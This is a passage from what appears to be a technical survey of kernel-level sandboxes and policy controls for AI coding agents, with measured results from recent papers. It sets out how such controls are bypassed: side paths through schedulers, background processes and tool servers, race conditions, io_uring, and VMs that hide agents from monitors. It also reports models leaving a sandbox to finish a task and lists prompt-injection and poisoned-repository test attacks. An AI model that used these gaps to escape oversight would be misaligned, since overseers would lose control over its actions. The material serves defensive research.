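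gVisor therefore doesn't replace rules about files. Its main benefit is that a program inside the sandbox has much less contact with the machine's kernel, so a bug in that kernel is harder to exploit. The Sentry runs under its own strict seccomp filter, and an attacker who takes control of it still has to get past that filter. This goes some way towards the reference monitor's requirement of a checking mechanism small enough to verify, though the Sentry is still a large program. In July 2026 OpenAI reported a sandbox problem to the gVisor team, which released a fix the following week. The team said that exploiting it required a non-standard configuration that gVisor's documentation discourages.

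gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls or work with many files, but has little effect on long calculations. This is awkward for programming agents, because installing packages and compiling code involve a great many small files. It also doesn't implement every Linux call, so some tools may not run.

### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines several of these mechanisms to sandbox agents' commands on a programmer's own machine. It applies each rule at the earliest point where the rule can be decided safely. If a rule can be decided before the command starts, Sandlock gives it to Landlock or a seccomp filter, and the kernel enforces it alone. If the decision depends on something known only at run time, such as the address a program is connecting to, a seccomp filter passes the call to a small supervisor. Sandlock refuses any operation that neither the kernel nor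 the supervisor can check without a race condition.

Landlock can protect the database with a fixed rule, so the supervisor isn't needed. Sandlock can also capture changes to files instead of allowing or refusing them. In this mode, the supervisor intercepts the deletion and records it in a separate layer. The script continues as if the database were gone, but the original file is unchanged. When the command ends, the harness can apply the changes, discard them or show them to the user first. This suits agents because a list of deleted files is easier for a person to judge than a script is. Sandlock can't take back messages the command has already sent over the network.

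#### How Sandlock avoids the race

Wang and Zheng use seccomp notification for security decisions, despite the manual's warning. For a network connection, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so changing the original address afterward has no effect.

Starting a program is harder because a supervisor can't do it on another process's behalf. Before the harness inspects a new program's arguments, Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could change the memory containing them, and it refuses the call if it can't freeze them all. Wang and Zheng treat these arguments as a clue about what the agent is doing but don't rely on them for protection, since an attacker can rename a program or write a new one. A harness might use the clue to withdraw network access when an agent stops installing packages and starts running their code.

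The design addresses the specific objection in the manual, but the evaluation is a weak test of it. Wang and Zheng, who call the evaluation preliminary, report ten checks of what Sandlock allows and denies, including reads and writes outside the permitted folders, connections to unapproved addresses and limits on memory. Sandlock passed all ten, but none of them was an attempt to exploit a race. Its protection depends on the Linux kernel and on about 7,000 lines of its own code. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, whose public code repository hosts Sandlock.

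#### Measured costs

Wang and Zheng ran their tests on a machine with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, which took about 6 milliseconds in total. The same command took about 44 times as long in Docker. An agent that runs hundreds of short commands would save noticeable time with Sandlock, although a harness can also keep one Docker container open and run many commands inside it.

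In another test, Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, handled 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, it reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed. The test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so it mostly shows that kernel rules add little overhead and provides little evidence about the supervisor.

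In a separate test, the supervisor raised the median time for two sandboxed programs to exchange a short message and reply from 20 to 55 microseconds. That delay hardly matters for a request to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. It could slow a large build, which may open many thousands of files, because the default method of capturing changes sends each of those calls to the supervisor. Wang and Zheng don't report a test of such a build, but they did run Python, Node, `make` and `pytest` successfully after giving each tool access to its temporary folders.

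### What coding agents use

Claude Code and Codex rely mainly on rules that the harness sets before a command starts. On macOS, both use Seatbelt, the sandbox built into Apple's kernel. The harness supplies a profile of permitted operations and folders, and the kernel applies it to the command and its child processes. A profile that allows writing only in `/work/app` would block the deletion of the database.

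On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own view of the file system. The harness can make the whole disk read-only except for `/work/app`, and the kernel then rejects the deletion because the database appears to be on a read-only file system. Bubblewrap changes which files system calls can reach and doesn't inspect the individual calls. Codex has combined seccomp with Landlock in some versions and with bubblewrap in others.

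Both companies also use gVisor for code that runs on their own servers. Most programmers don't need it on a laptop, where the most likely accident is a command deleting the wrong folder. A fixed rule enforced by the kernel is enough to prevent that if the folder is outside the project.

The table compares the mechanisms using the attempt to delete `customers.db`. The start-up times are Wang and Zheng's approximate figures.

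| Mechanism | What triggers it | What it can read | Before the deletion? | Possible answers | Cost and main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ptrace | Every system call, at its start and end | Registers and memory, including the file name | Yes | Allow, change, skip, return an error | Two stops per call; the name can change after the check |
| seccomp, strict mode | Any call outside a very short list | Call number | Yes | Allow or kill | Too strict for a shell |
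| seccomp, filter mode | Every system call | Call number and raw arguments | Yes | Allow, log, return an error, signal, pass on, kill | Cheap; can't tell one file name from another |
| seccomp notification | Calls chosen by a filter | Arguments and, through the supervisor, memory | Yes | Allow, return an error, act on the process's behalf | Extra delay per call; allowing the original call risks a race |
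| Landlock | Access to a controlled file or port | The file and its folders, or the port number | Yes | Allow or return an error | Cheap; can't make exceptions inside a permitted folder |
| eBPF on a security hook | A sensitive operation | The kernel's record of the file, and earlier events | Yes | Allow, return an error, kill | Needs administrator privileges |
| eBPF on a tracepoint | A chosen event in the kernel | Details of the event | No | Report or kill | The database is already gone |
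| gVisor | Every call from inside the sandbox | The full request | Yes | Carry out, refuse, or apply to a temporary copy | About 200 ms to start; slow with many calls or files |
| bubblewrap | Access to files, after it has arranged the folders | Nothing; the kernel checks the request | Yes | The kernel allows or returns an error | About 30 ms to start; no decisions while the command runs |
| Sandlock | Kernel rules, plus calls chosen for the supervisor | Depends on the rule | Yes | Allow, return an error, kill, or capture the change for review | About 6 ms to start; supervised calls take longer |

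## Which actions a control can check

A script that tries to delete a database has to ask the kernel, and the kernel can refuse. This suggests that checking system calls could stop an agent from doing any harm at all. The full argument has three premises:

1. Every effect outside a process's own memory needs a system call.
2. Software can check every such call by the agent's process tree before the call takes effect.
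3. The checker can tell harmful calls from harmless ones.

If all three hold, the checker can stop every harmful action.

*Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) makes a more cautious version of this argument for Systrace. It says that restricting system calls may prevent harm because they are the only way to make persistent changes to a system. It adds that writing an accurate policy is still a problem, which raises doubt about the third premise. That premise is about meaning, because a request to delete a file doesn't show whether anyone wanted it deleted. The other two are about engineering, and researchers can test them by listing the ways an agent can act.

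### Does every effect need a system call?

A control that intercepts system calls can check nearly every effect an agent has. According to *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025), "nearly all" interactions with the operating system involve system calls. The exceptions it discusses, such as asking for the time, are harmless because they change nothing.

A more serious exception is io_uring, a Linux facility for fast input and output. A program using it places requests in memory it shares with the kernel (*io_uring(7)*). Debian's copy of the manual describes a polling mode in which the kernel keeps collecting these requests, so the program needn't make a system call for each one and a seccomp filter would miss them. However, a filter can refuse the system call that sets up the shared memory. Landlock's checks also still apply, because the kernel runs them when it opens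 or removes a file, however the request arrived.

Two programs that share memory can also exchange data without system calls, but one of them still has to make a call to save the data or send it over a network. Even an action on a remote server starts with a local call to send data. Every effect therefore goes through the kernel, so premise one holds, with the small correction that some effects have no system call of their own.

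### Can software check every call first?

Gómez Moreno and colleagues found that two fast interception tools miss some system calls, including those a program makes while starting up. The tools rewrite the program's machine code so that its calls go to the checker. Ordinary software could also switch them off by accident, and one of the researchers' own test programs did. Both tools work inside the program they check. The kernel's own mechanisms are more dependable, and the researchers' replacement tool uses one of them, ptrace, to cover the start-up period.

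A second problem is that an agent can act through processes outside its own tree. Garfinkel describes this in *Traps and Pitfalls*, drawing on experience building Janus, an early sandbox based on system calls. A sandboxed program that can't open a file may be able to ask a system service to open it. Agents do something similar in ordinary work, for instance when they ask Docker to start a container. The checker can refuse the request to Docker, but once the container starts, its processes run outside the agent's tree. Anthropic has also seen models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and a control that covers only the sandbox can't check what they do outside it.

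Developers can also overestimate how much their controls check. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental operating system that checks agents' actions in the kernel. Son first claimed that it checked all 123 paths from agents to the system, then withdrew the claim and recounted, listing 59 paths. The system checks 43 of these, and another 10 need no check because they only read information or touch nothing the policy covers. The remaining 6 reach protected resources unchecked.

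### Fifteen paths on paper

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) does a similar count for agents in general. It lists 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect, such as starting another program, calling a tool server or delegating to a second agent. It then works out which paths a control could check from each of eight placements, including one with no control. A path counts as checked if it crosses the control, and as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks it. Otherwise the action bypasses the control.

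Several placements use a gateway, a program that forwards requests from the harness to its tool servers. The table leaves out paths whose outcome depends on how a company sets up its system.

| Placement | Paths checked | What the control can read |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP, the web's protocol | 1 | The content of the tool calls it forwards |
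| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1, and 1 prevented | The same |
| The same again, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3, and 1 prevented | The same |
| The harness's own permissions | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| The harness's permissions plus a gateway | 5 | All of the above |
| A policy engine inside the harness | 5 | The arguments' values |
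| The kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and the history of processes |

The only path that the kernel can't check at all is a tool that runs inside the harness and changes nothing but the harness's own memory. Five paths bypass every placement outside the kernel:

- The harness's own code reads or writes a file directly.
- The agent's code contacts a helper on the same machine, such as a local database, which acts for it.
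- The agent gives a job to a scheduler or container service, which runs it later.
- A command leaves a process running in the background after the tool call has ended.
- A tool server sends a request back to the harness.

Adding a gateway to the harness's permissions doesn't help with any of these. The kernel can check four of them, and it can check the scheduled job if the job eventually triggers a monitored event.

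The analysis may be too pessimistic about the first path, because Claude Code's permission rules cover the file-editing tools that Toyoda and colleagues give as an example. The list of fifteen paths may also be incomplete. The researchers compiled it in discussion with two AI models and have no proof that there are no others.

### What the runs found

guardscope is also a program for measuring coverage. It replays a fixed set of actions through a real harness, with no language model involved, and collects the control's record of what it decided. It compares this with a record from the kernel, made by an eBPF sensor called Tracee. If the kernel recorded an action and the control has no decision for it, the action bypassed the control. Before each measurement, guardscope tries an action that the policy forbids and continues only if the control refuses it. Otherwise a control that was still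 starting up would appear to miss everything.

The 15 actions in the test set don't correspond to the 15 paths. Seven of the actions are tool calls. The other eight write files, start programs, read credentials or open network connections directly. Together they cover only four paths.

When Toyoda and colleagues combined the harness's permissions with a gateway from Microsoft, the controls checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. At the kernel level, they used ActPlane, which enforces rules about agents' actions with eBPF. ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions, allowing six and killing a newly started program. It missed a message sent over UDP and all seven tool calls.

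This looks much worse than 13 paths out of 15 because the figure of 13 assumes that a control in the kernel has a hook for every relevant event. A hook is a point in the kernel where a control has attached its checks, and a real control has only the hooks its developers installed. A tool call to a running server is a message sent through a pipe or a network connection, and ActPlane had no hook that covered those messages. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) promise only that the system checks "every event delivered to a configured hook", which is much weaker than premise two.

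A control that misses a message to a tool server may still catch the harmful action that follows. A local tool server is usually a child process of the harness, so a hook on file deletion could catch a deletion by the server. If the server is remote, a local control can check the message but not what the server does after receiving it.

Based on these counts, the harness's permissions and ActPlane together would have checked every action except the UDP message, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't run them together. They recommend combining controls at different layers. Most of the products they classified sit in places where they can check only a narrow range of actions, and gateways are the largest group.

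The runs are weak evidence for the figure of 13. The researchers tested only four of those 13 paths, and ActPlane missed every action on two of the four. The other nine paths rest on analysis alone. The researchers say the runs confirmed their analysis, but for the kernel this is true only if 13 is an upper limit.

The kernel run also provides little evidence about whether a control can check actions *before* they take effect. In this run, ActPlane used tracepoints instead of security hooks, so it could kill a process but not refuse a call. Its programs failed to load on two other versions of the Linux kernel.

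### Isolation can hide the agent

A control in the kernel can check only the system calls made to that kernel. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs its commands in a virtual machine. The commands make their system calls to the virtual machine's kernel, so a sensor on the user's computer doesn't receive them.

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the processes on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. Anthropic reports that when companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. From the outside, the virtual machine looks like a single process. Administrators can export logs of what happened in it, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

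Anthropic has since moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because they were harder to audit inside it. A company's security software can now monitor those servers as it does other programs, but the virtual machine no longer confines them. A company that wants both strong isolation and live monitoring would need sensors both inside and outside the virtual machine.

### Breadth against meaning

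The placements that check the most paths have the least information about each action. Suppose an agent reads the file `/data/r.txt`. A gateway receives a request to use the tool `read_file` on that file. The harness also has the session, including what the user asked for. The kernel receives a request to open the file from a process with a certain parent. Nothing in this request identifies the tool call behind it, and the kernel receives similar requests from every other program on the machine.

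*AgentSight* (2025), which describes a monitoring tool, calls the distance between an agent's intent and its low-level actions a "semantic gap". *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for agent controls, treats this gap as a limit on what kernel controls should do. These controls work well for fixed bans, such as blocking connections to a certain address, but they can't determine whether an action fits the user's request. The specification therefore recommends them as a backstop and doesn't allow a product that relies on them alone to claim full compliance.

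Some systems try to recover the missing context. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) presents Argus, which uses eBPF to record events in both the agent's software and the kernel, then matches them. Matching is easier in a test than in real use, where nobody knows in advance which files an agent will open. For actions that left no decision record, guardscope could match kernel events to actions by their targets because the researchers had fixed those targets in advance.

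### A check can give the wrong answer

In guardscope, "checked" means only that an action reached a control that could evaluate it, so a control that approved everything could still get a perfect coverage score. The network filter that let an agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account had checked the connection and applied its rule correctly.

A checker can also misapply a clear rule. Janus kept its own record of each network connection's type instead of asking the kernel. If the record became wrong, a program could open a kind of connection that the policy banned. According to Garfinkel, experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and several other people read it, but nobody found the mistake until a rewrite several years later.

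Perhaps more often, the checker doesn't have the rule it needs. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the language models that approve actions in three coding agents, using tasks such as cleaning up files and restarting services. Of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the checker approved 54% in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorised actions. The results gave no statistically significant evidence that any of the three could distinguish authorised from unauthorised actions, but the samples were small, with only 24 unauthorised actions for Claude Code.

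These figures make the checkers look worse than they are, because 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one task, for example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the checkers approved between 8% and 26% of the same unauthorised actions and blocked only 2–3% of the authorised ones.

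In a separate test with nine models, the checkers approved close to 60% of unauthorised actions, even when given more facts about the files, such as who owned them. The share fell to 9% when the request said whose files the agent could delete, and to 1% when the checkers also had the facts about the files.

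## Turning a ban into rules the system can enforce

Many software projects keep a file of instructions for agents, usually named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, with lines such as "run the tests before committing". A programmer knows what this means, but the kernel only handles requests to start programs, open files and make connections. Someone has to decide which program runs the tests, whether a failed run counts, and which later edits make an earlier run out of date. Until then, the harness can only pass the line to the model as advice.

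### Four kinds of ban

Zheng and colleagues, who built ActPlane, studied how many of these instructions a system could enforce. In May 2026 they collected the instruction files of 64 popular code repositories and split them into 2,116 statements. About 64% of the statements (1,361) were policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest described the project. The researchers sorted the policies by what a checker would need to know:

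| Kind of policy | Example | Share | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event | "Never push to main directly" | 29% | The request itself |
| Several events | "Run the full test suite before committing" | 16% | A record of earlier events |
| File contents | "Prefer const over let" | 38% | The text of the file |
| Not observable by the system | "Always explain your reasoning before changes" | 17% | A judgement about what the model wrote |

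Language models did most of the sorting, and people checked a sample of 100 statements. The sample of repositories favoured AI-agent projects, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

The first three kinds make up the 83% of policies that Zheng and colleagues call observable by the system. ActPlane targets only 607 policies, or 45%, because it excludes rules about file contents. Policies that depend on several events are the smallest group, but 81% of the repositories had at least one.

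Rules about file contents need a program that can parse code. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) uses language models to turn instruction files into such programs. For example, the code editor VS Code has a style rule against unnecessary parentheses in certain functions. ContextCov parses the agent's code and reports the file and line where they appear. It interprets unclear instructions strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project, even if the instruction was meant for only one folder. Human reviewers judged 82.8% of 384 violations it reported in existing code to be real.

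On 300 programming tasks, 88.3% of the agent's final changes broke no rules with ContextCov, compared with 67.0% when the agent was only given the instructions. ContextCov's own checks scored the changes, which favours an agent that has just received feedback from those checks. Sharma intends ContextCov for well-meaning agents that make mistakes and doesn't present it as a defence against attackers.

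Most policies also leave out details that a checker needs. Only 26.4% of the observable ones were complete as written. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved an update. Among policies about several events, 95% were incomplete in one of these ways. A vendor therefore can't ship a fixed set of rules that covers most of what projects ask for.

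### How ActPlane works

Zheng and colleagues propose that the agent fill in the details, because it has already read the project and the task. It writes rules in a small language, and ActPlane enforces them in the kernel. One of their examples comes from a project written in Go and requires passing tests before a commit. Adapted to a Python project, it looks like this:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

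rule tests-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
    unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
    since write "src/**"
  because "Run pytest before committing."
```

If one of the agent's processes starts `git commit`, ActPlane kills it, unless the test program `pytest` has finished successfully since the last change to a file in `src`. A typical session might go like this:

| Step | What the agent does | May it commit now? |
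|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edits `src/app.py` | No |
| 2 | Runs `pytest`, and a test fails | No |
| 3 | Fixes `src/app.py` | No |
| 4 | Runs `pytest`, and all tests pass | Yes |
| 5 | Edits `README.md` | Yes |
| 6 | Edits `src/app.py` again | No |
| 7 | Runs a script that calls `git commit` | ActPlane kills `git` and returns the explanation |

A command rule would probably miss step 7, but ActPlane reacts when `git` starts, no matter which program starts it. Killing the process is soon enough here because the forbidden operation is only the start of `git`, which comes before the commit.

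The rule still differs from the sentence it came from. An agent could commit after running `pytest` on a single file, or after running `pytest --version`, which runs no tests. The system might refuse a commit from an agent that ran the tests properly with `python -m pytest`, because the program that starts is `python`. Edits to the tests wouldn't require a new run unless the tests were in `src`. A longer, more careful rule could fix some of these problems.

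#### Labels

`AGENT` in the example is a label that ActPlane attaches to the process running `claude`, and every process that `claude` starts inherits it. Labels also spread through files. Suppose a rule prohibits sending data from `.env`, which often contains passwords, over the network. A script that reads `.env` receives a label, and so does any file the script then writes. If another program reads that file and tries to connect to a server, ActPlane blocks the connection.

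This handles a case that Galletta's example policy for BPFence doesn't, where one process reads a secret and another makes the connection. The drawback is that labels record where data might have gone, so a script that reads `.env` and then writes an unrelated report still passes the label to the report. Because ordinary operations never remove labels, a long session can end up with many harmless files that the agent can't send anywhere.

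#### Enforcement and explanations

A compiler turns the rules into tables for an eBPF program in the kernel. The program stores each object's labels as bits in a 64-bit number, so passing them on takes a single operation. ActPlane supports up to 128 rules at once, and the largest project in the study had 66 policies.

Each rule can block an operation before it happens, kill the process afterwards, or notify the agent and let the operation continue. Blocking works only at a security hook, so Galletta's compiler for BPFence rejects a rule to block an event that the kernel can only observe. This is better than accepting the rule and failing to enforce it.

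The kernel's usual error message doesn't identify which rule the agent broke. ActPlane looks up the rule's explanation and writes it to a file, and the harness passes it to the model. In the example, the agent learns that it should run `pytest`.

#### Tightening but not loosening

Every process tree has its own set of rules, which includes all the rules of its parent. An agent can add rules for itself and for agents it starts, but it can't remove or weaken the ones it inherited. For instance, a main agent could confine a helper to one folder.

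The kernel checks whether each added rule would loosen a limit, even indirectly. For example, if an inherited rule forbids an action unless a certain label is present, the agent can't add a rule that creates that label.

### How well ActPlane works

GPT-5.5 translated all 607 policies into rules that compiled, for about three cents each. Two thirds of the resulting clauses only notify the agent and don't prevent anything.

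Zheng and colleagues then tested 38 of the policies in five scenarios each. The agent complied with the policy in two scenarios and broke it in the other three, either directly, through a script, or through a file that appeared harmless. The agent could continue for up to five steps after each scenario, and a language model judged the outcome.

ActPlane resolved 86 of the 114 violations, 2.0 to 3.2 times as many as each of the four alternatives. Three of the alternatives, which resolved 38 to 44 violations each, were existing kinds of control: a model that judges tool calls, text patterns, and a system that tracks data between tool calls. Most of ActPlane's advantage came from violations involving scripts and hidden actions.

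The figure of 3.2 comes from the fourth alternative, ActPlane without its explanations. It detected nearly as many violations as the full version (75% compared with 77%), but the agent complied in only 31% of the detected cases, compared with 98% with explanations. The scoring partly accounts for this gap. The judge counted a violation as resolved if the agent learned of it and might try to comply, even if the forbidden action had already happened. The test therefore measures correction more than prevention, and explanations were bound to raise the score.

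ActPlane also interfered in 18 of the 76 compliant scenarios, compared with 24 to 28 for the three existing controls. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18. When the researchers showed the rule-writing model the 28 violations its rules had missed, the revised rules caught 26. The rules can therefore be repaired, but this test doesn't measure how well they would work on new violations.

In full programming tasks, the effect on compliance was small. Zheng and colleagues chose 21 tasks with enforceable rules from a benchmark of 217. Scores for doing what the user asked rose by 9.9 points, and scores for following rules rose by 2.8.

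The safety test used 361 workplace tasks, such as leaking passwords or wiping a system's settings. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these cases, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. A separate agent wrote the rules beforehand from the task description. Because the tasks in this benchmark call for the unsafe action, that agent had a good idea of what to forbid. It wouldn't have if an agent did something harmful that nobody had mentioned. The 28 missed cases included harmful messages or file contents and changes inside a service such as a database.

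ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded. Compiling the Linux kernel, which starts many processes and opens many files, took 6.5% longer with 32 rules and up to 8.4% longer with 100. No rule was broken during these measurements.

### Dogwood and Tether

Rules that depend on earlier events are easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an example from Dogwood, Amazon's language for rules about sequences of tool calls. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total, and the rule adds up completed transfers. If the agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, none has been completed yet, so the rule allows all three. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up *requested* transfers, blocks the third.

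Mathematical proof can find some mistakes of this kind. Amazon's older language, Cedar, supports automated analysis of its rules, but Dogwood's rules about history don't support it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind system that allows proofs about whole sequences of actions.

In the main example, an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential list of servers over the report, and runs the same upload command again. Tether has to allow the first upload and refuse the second, although the commands are identical. It does this with labels, as ActPlane does. The list starts out labelled "sensitive", copying it over the report gives the report the same label, and a rule permits uploading only public files.

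Tether differs from ActPlane mainly in giving each command a trial run. It puts the command's file changes in a temporary layer, as Sandlock can, and it also records the system calls and holds network requests. Tether then translates the system calls into simpler actions, such as "copy this file to that one", and compares these with the rules. It keeps the changes only if the rules allow every action, so a command that breaks a rule halfway through leaves no partial changes behind.

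Sistla and colleagues wrote the rule language in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs. They proved, for example, that under their test policy an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data cannot gain administrator rights through any sequence of permitted actions. The proofs assume that Tether interprets the system calls correctly. An agent instructed to find gaps in that interpretation succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after repairs.

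In recordings from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Claude Code's automatic approver blocked 91.6% of the same harmful runs and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless ones. However, Sistla and colleagues counted only runs in which Tether could interpret every action, which excluded background processes and databases. They also refined the shared rules over several rounds on traces from the benchmarks, so the rules might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

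Systems of this type cannot stop some harmful runs, such as when an agent puts malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a language model to inspect the content.

Tether has the same problem with labels as ActPlane. When an agent runs `grep -r` to search every file in a folder, the command opens the secret files too. Tether then treats the agent as having read the secrets and blocks its later actions. This caused 17 of the 74 false alarms.

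### Who should write the rules?

Zheng and colleagues let an agent write its own rules, which they say can only add to its limits. If the agent has followed a planted instruction, it could write rules that forbid nothing, but the rules loaded before it started would still apply. Zheng and colleagues claim a safety guarantee only for those earlier rules. The agent's own rules are meant to help a cooperative agent avoid mistakes.

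This is a good but partial answer. It means someone else has to write any rule that must hold against a hijacked agent, and that author needs the same details about the project.

A separate language model could turn the ban into rules. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write rules for each task from only the user's request and the documentation of the agent's tools. Outsiders normally can't influence these rules, because the model hasn't read any web pages or emails. For example, if a user asks the agent to refund last week's sender, the agent must first list the transactions, and may then send money only to a sender and in an amount on that list.

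Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether any permitted sequence of tool calls would achieve the attacker's goal. The rules excluded 93–95% of attacks on a benchmark of short tasks and 62–85% on one with longer tasks. However, the model writes rules about data it hasn't seen. One rule blocked legitimate work because it required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". With the rules, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 short tasks.

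A model can misunderstand a sentence even when nobody has attacked it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, found that every enforcement system it covered assumed a correct policy and none examined what happens when the policy is wrong. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) provide some evidence of how often a policy might be wrong. They asked a model to translate 372 sentences about access rights into a policy language. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the results passed all the tests, which included tests of style. With a series of smaller steps and automatic checks, 50.3% passed.

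The single prompt produced wrong translations for 62.5% of the prohibitions. Some of the wrong translations compiled without errors but contained no active rule against the forbidden action, so the fact that all 607 of ActPlane's translations compiled is weak evidence that they were right. Zheng and colleagues had other models check all 607 and people check 100, but they don't report an error rate.

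Rules written by users can fail too. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated agent. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting something. The share of actions beyond the user's request that this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed each action individually. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved most of the agent's requests. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, 133 had a person's approval. The study provides little evidence about firm bans, because the participants rarely chose them.

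A developer could also have a model draft the rules, then review them once before the agent starts. ContextCov saves its checks in a file that developers can edit, and ActPlane would treat rules approved this way as inherited limits. A reviewer could read a rule like `tests-first` in a few seconds but might take longer to notice that `pytest --version` would satisfy it.

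## Using a language model to judge system calls

When a programmer opens a terminal, the shell usually runs the commands in a start-up file such as `.bashrc`. An agent asked to make a new program available in the terminal may have to add a line to this file. The same change is suspicious if the task is to correct a README, because the added line would run whenever the programmer opened a terminal. A fixed rule has to allow the change for both tasks or refuse it for both.

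*AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents designed around checking whether an effect fits the declared task. AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel published in November 2026, uses a language model to make this check before the kernel carries out the system call.

### How AgentBouncer decides

AgentBouncer receives system calls through seccomp notification and first reduces each one to an access request with three parts: an operation, a resource and, for files, an access mode (read or write). When a shell throws away a command's output, for example, the request looks like this:

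```
open   /dev/null   write
```

AgentBouncer then looks for an answer in four places and uses the first one it finds:

1. A cache of the model's decisions on identical requests earlier in the same run.
2. A prepared profile of permissions that apply to every task.
3. A second cache, of folders and web addresses that the model has approved together with everything below them.
4. The model itself, which this section calls the judge.

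The default profile has 60 entries, all of them permissions. For example, they let a tool run the programs in `/bin`, read the shared libraries in `/lib` and stop processes that it started. Joos and Pradel included no refusals because they didn't want to tailor the profile to the attacks in their test. Users can add refusals, which override permissions.

The second cache helps when a tool writes many files in one place. If a test program creates a file in a temporary folder, the judge can approve the whole folder, since more files will probably follow. AgentBouncer empties both caches after each run because the next task may justify different access.

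The judge receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for it and the access request. It decides whether the task needs the access and whether the access is safe. It should refuse an unsafe request even if the agent needs it, and allow a safe one that is clearly necessary. For other requests, the weaker the need, the more certain the judge must be that the access will do no harm. An agent may therefore write a scratch file in `/tmp` to try out an idea, even if it's still unclear whether the idea will help. The judge can also allow the line in `.bashrc` for one task and refuse it for another.

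Network traffic needs an extra step because the system call for a connection contains only a numerical address and a port. Encryption hides the rest, so installing a package and uploading a password can look the same. AgentBouncer blocks all outgoing connections except those to its own proxy, a program that forwards web traffic. The proxy decrypts each web request and passes its address, method and content to the judge.

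When AgentBouncer refuses a call, the tool receives an ordinary permission error, as if its account lacked access. Many programs can already continue after such an error. Once the tool finishes, AgentBouncer adds a note about the judge's refusals to the output, so the agent can notice that the tool did something odd.

The Linux manual's warning about seccomp notification still applies if the kernel carries out the original call after approval. Joos and Pradel don't describe a defence against a program that changes the file name between approval and execution, and none of their test attacks did this.

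### Thousands of calls, a handful of questions

In runs without an attack, AgentBouncer made an average of 28,167 decisions per task. The profile resolved 96.69% of them and the caches another 3.28%, leaving an average of 7.8 decisions per task for the judge.

Without these shortcuts, the method would be impractical. The judge took about 3.3 seconds per request, so asking it about every system call would have added more than 25 hours and about $13 to each task. With the shortcuts, judging took about 25 seconds and cost less than half a cent per task.

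Mean task time still rose from 60 to 108 seconds. The judge accounts for roughly half of the increase, and intercepting so many calls presumably for much of the rest. Joos and Pradel consider the delay acceptable for agents that work through complex tasks with little supervision. They suggest that a faster, specialised model could reduce it.

The saving also means that 99.97% of decisions never reach the language model. AgentBouncer relies mostly on a fixed list and uses the model only for calls the list doesn't cover, so a mistake in the list or in a cached approval can undo a good judgement by the model.

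### The test with 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel took 85 harmful goals, based on a public collection of risky code, and tried to achieve each of them by four routes:

- **Prompt injection:** the task description includes a harmful command and presents it as necessary set-up.
- **Malicious tool:** a tool does what it advertises but also runs harmful code.
- **Poisoned environment:** a harmful script is already on the machine, and the task description presents it as a compulsory check.
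- **Poisoned repository:** harmful code runs when the agent runs the project's tests or imports the project.

The attacks' goals included sending data to an outside server and overwriting credentials. During each attack, the agent was also working on a programming problem from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of GitHub issues with hidden tests that check the solution. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent's model and the judge. Everything ran in isolated containers with decoy files.

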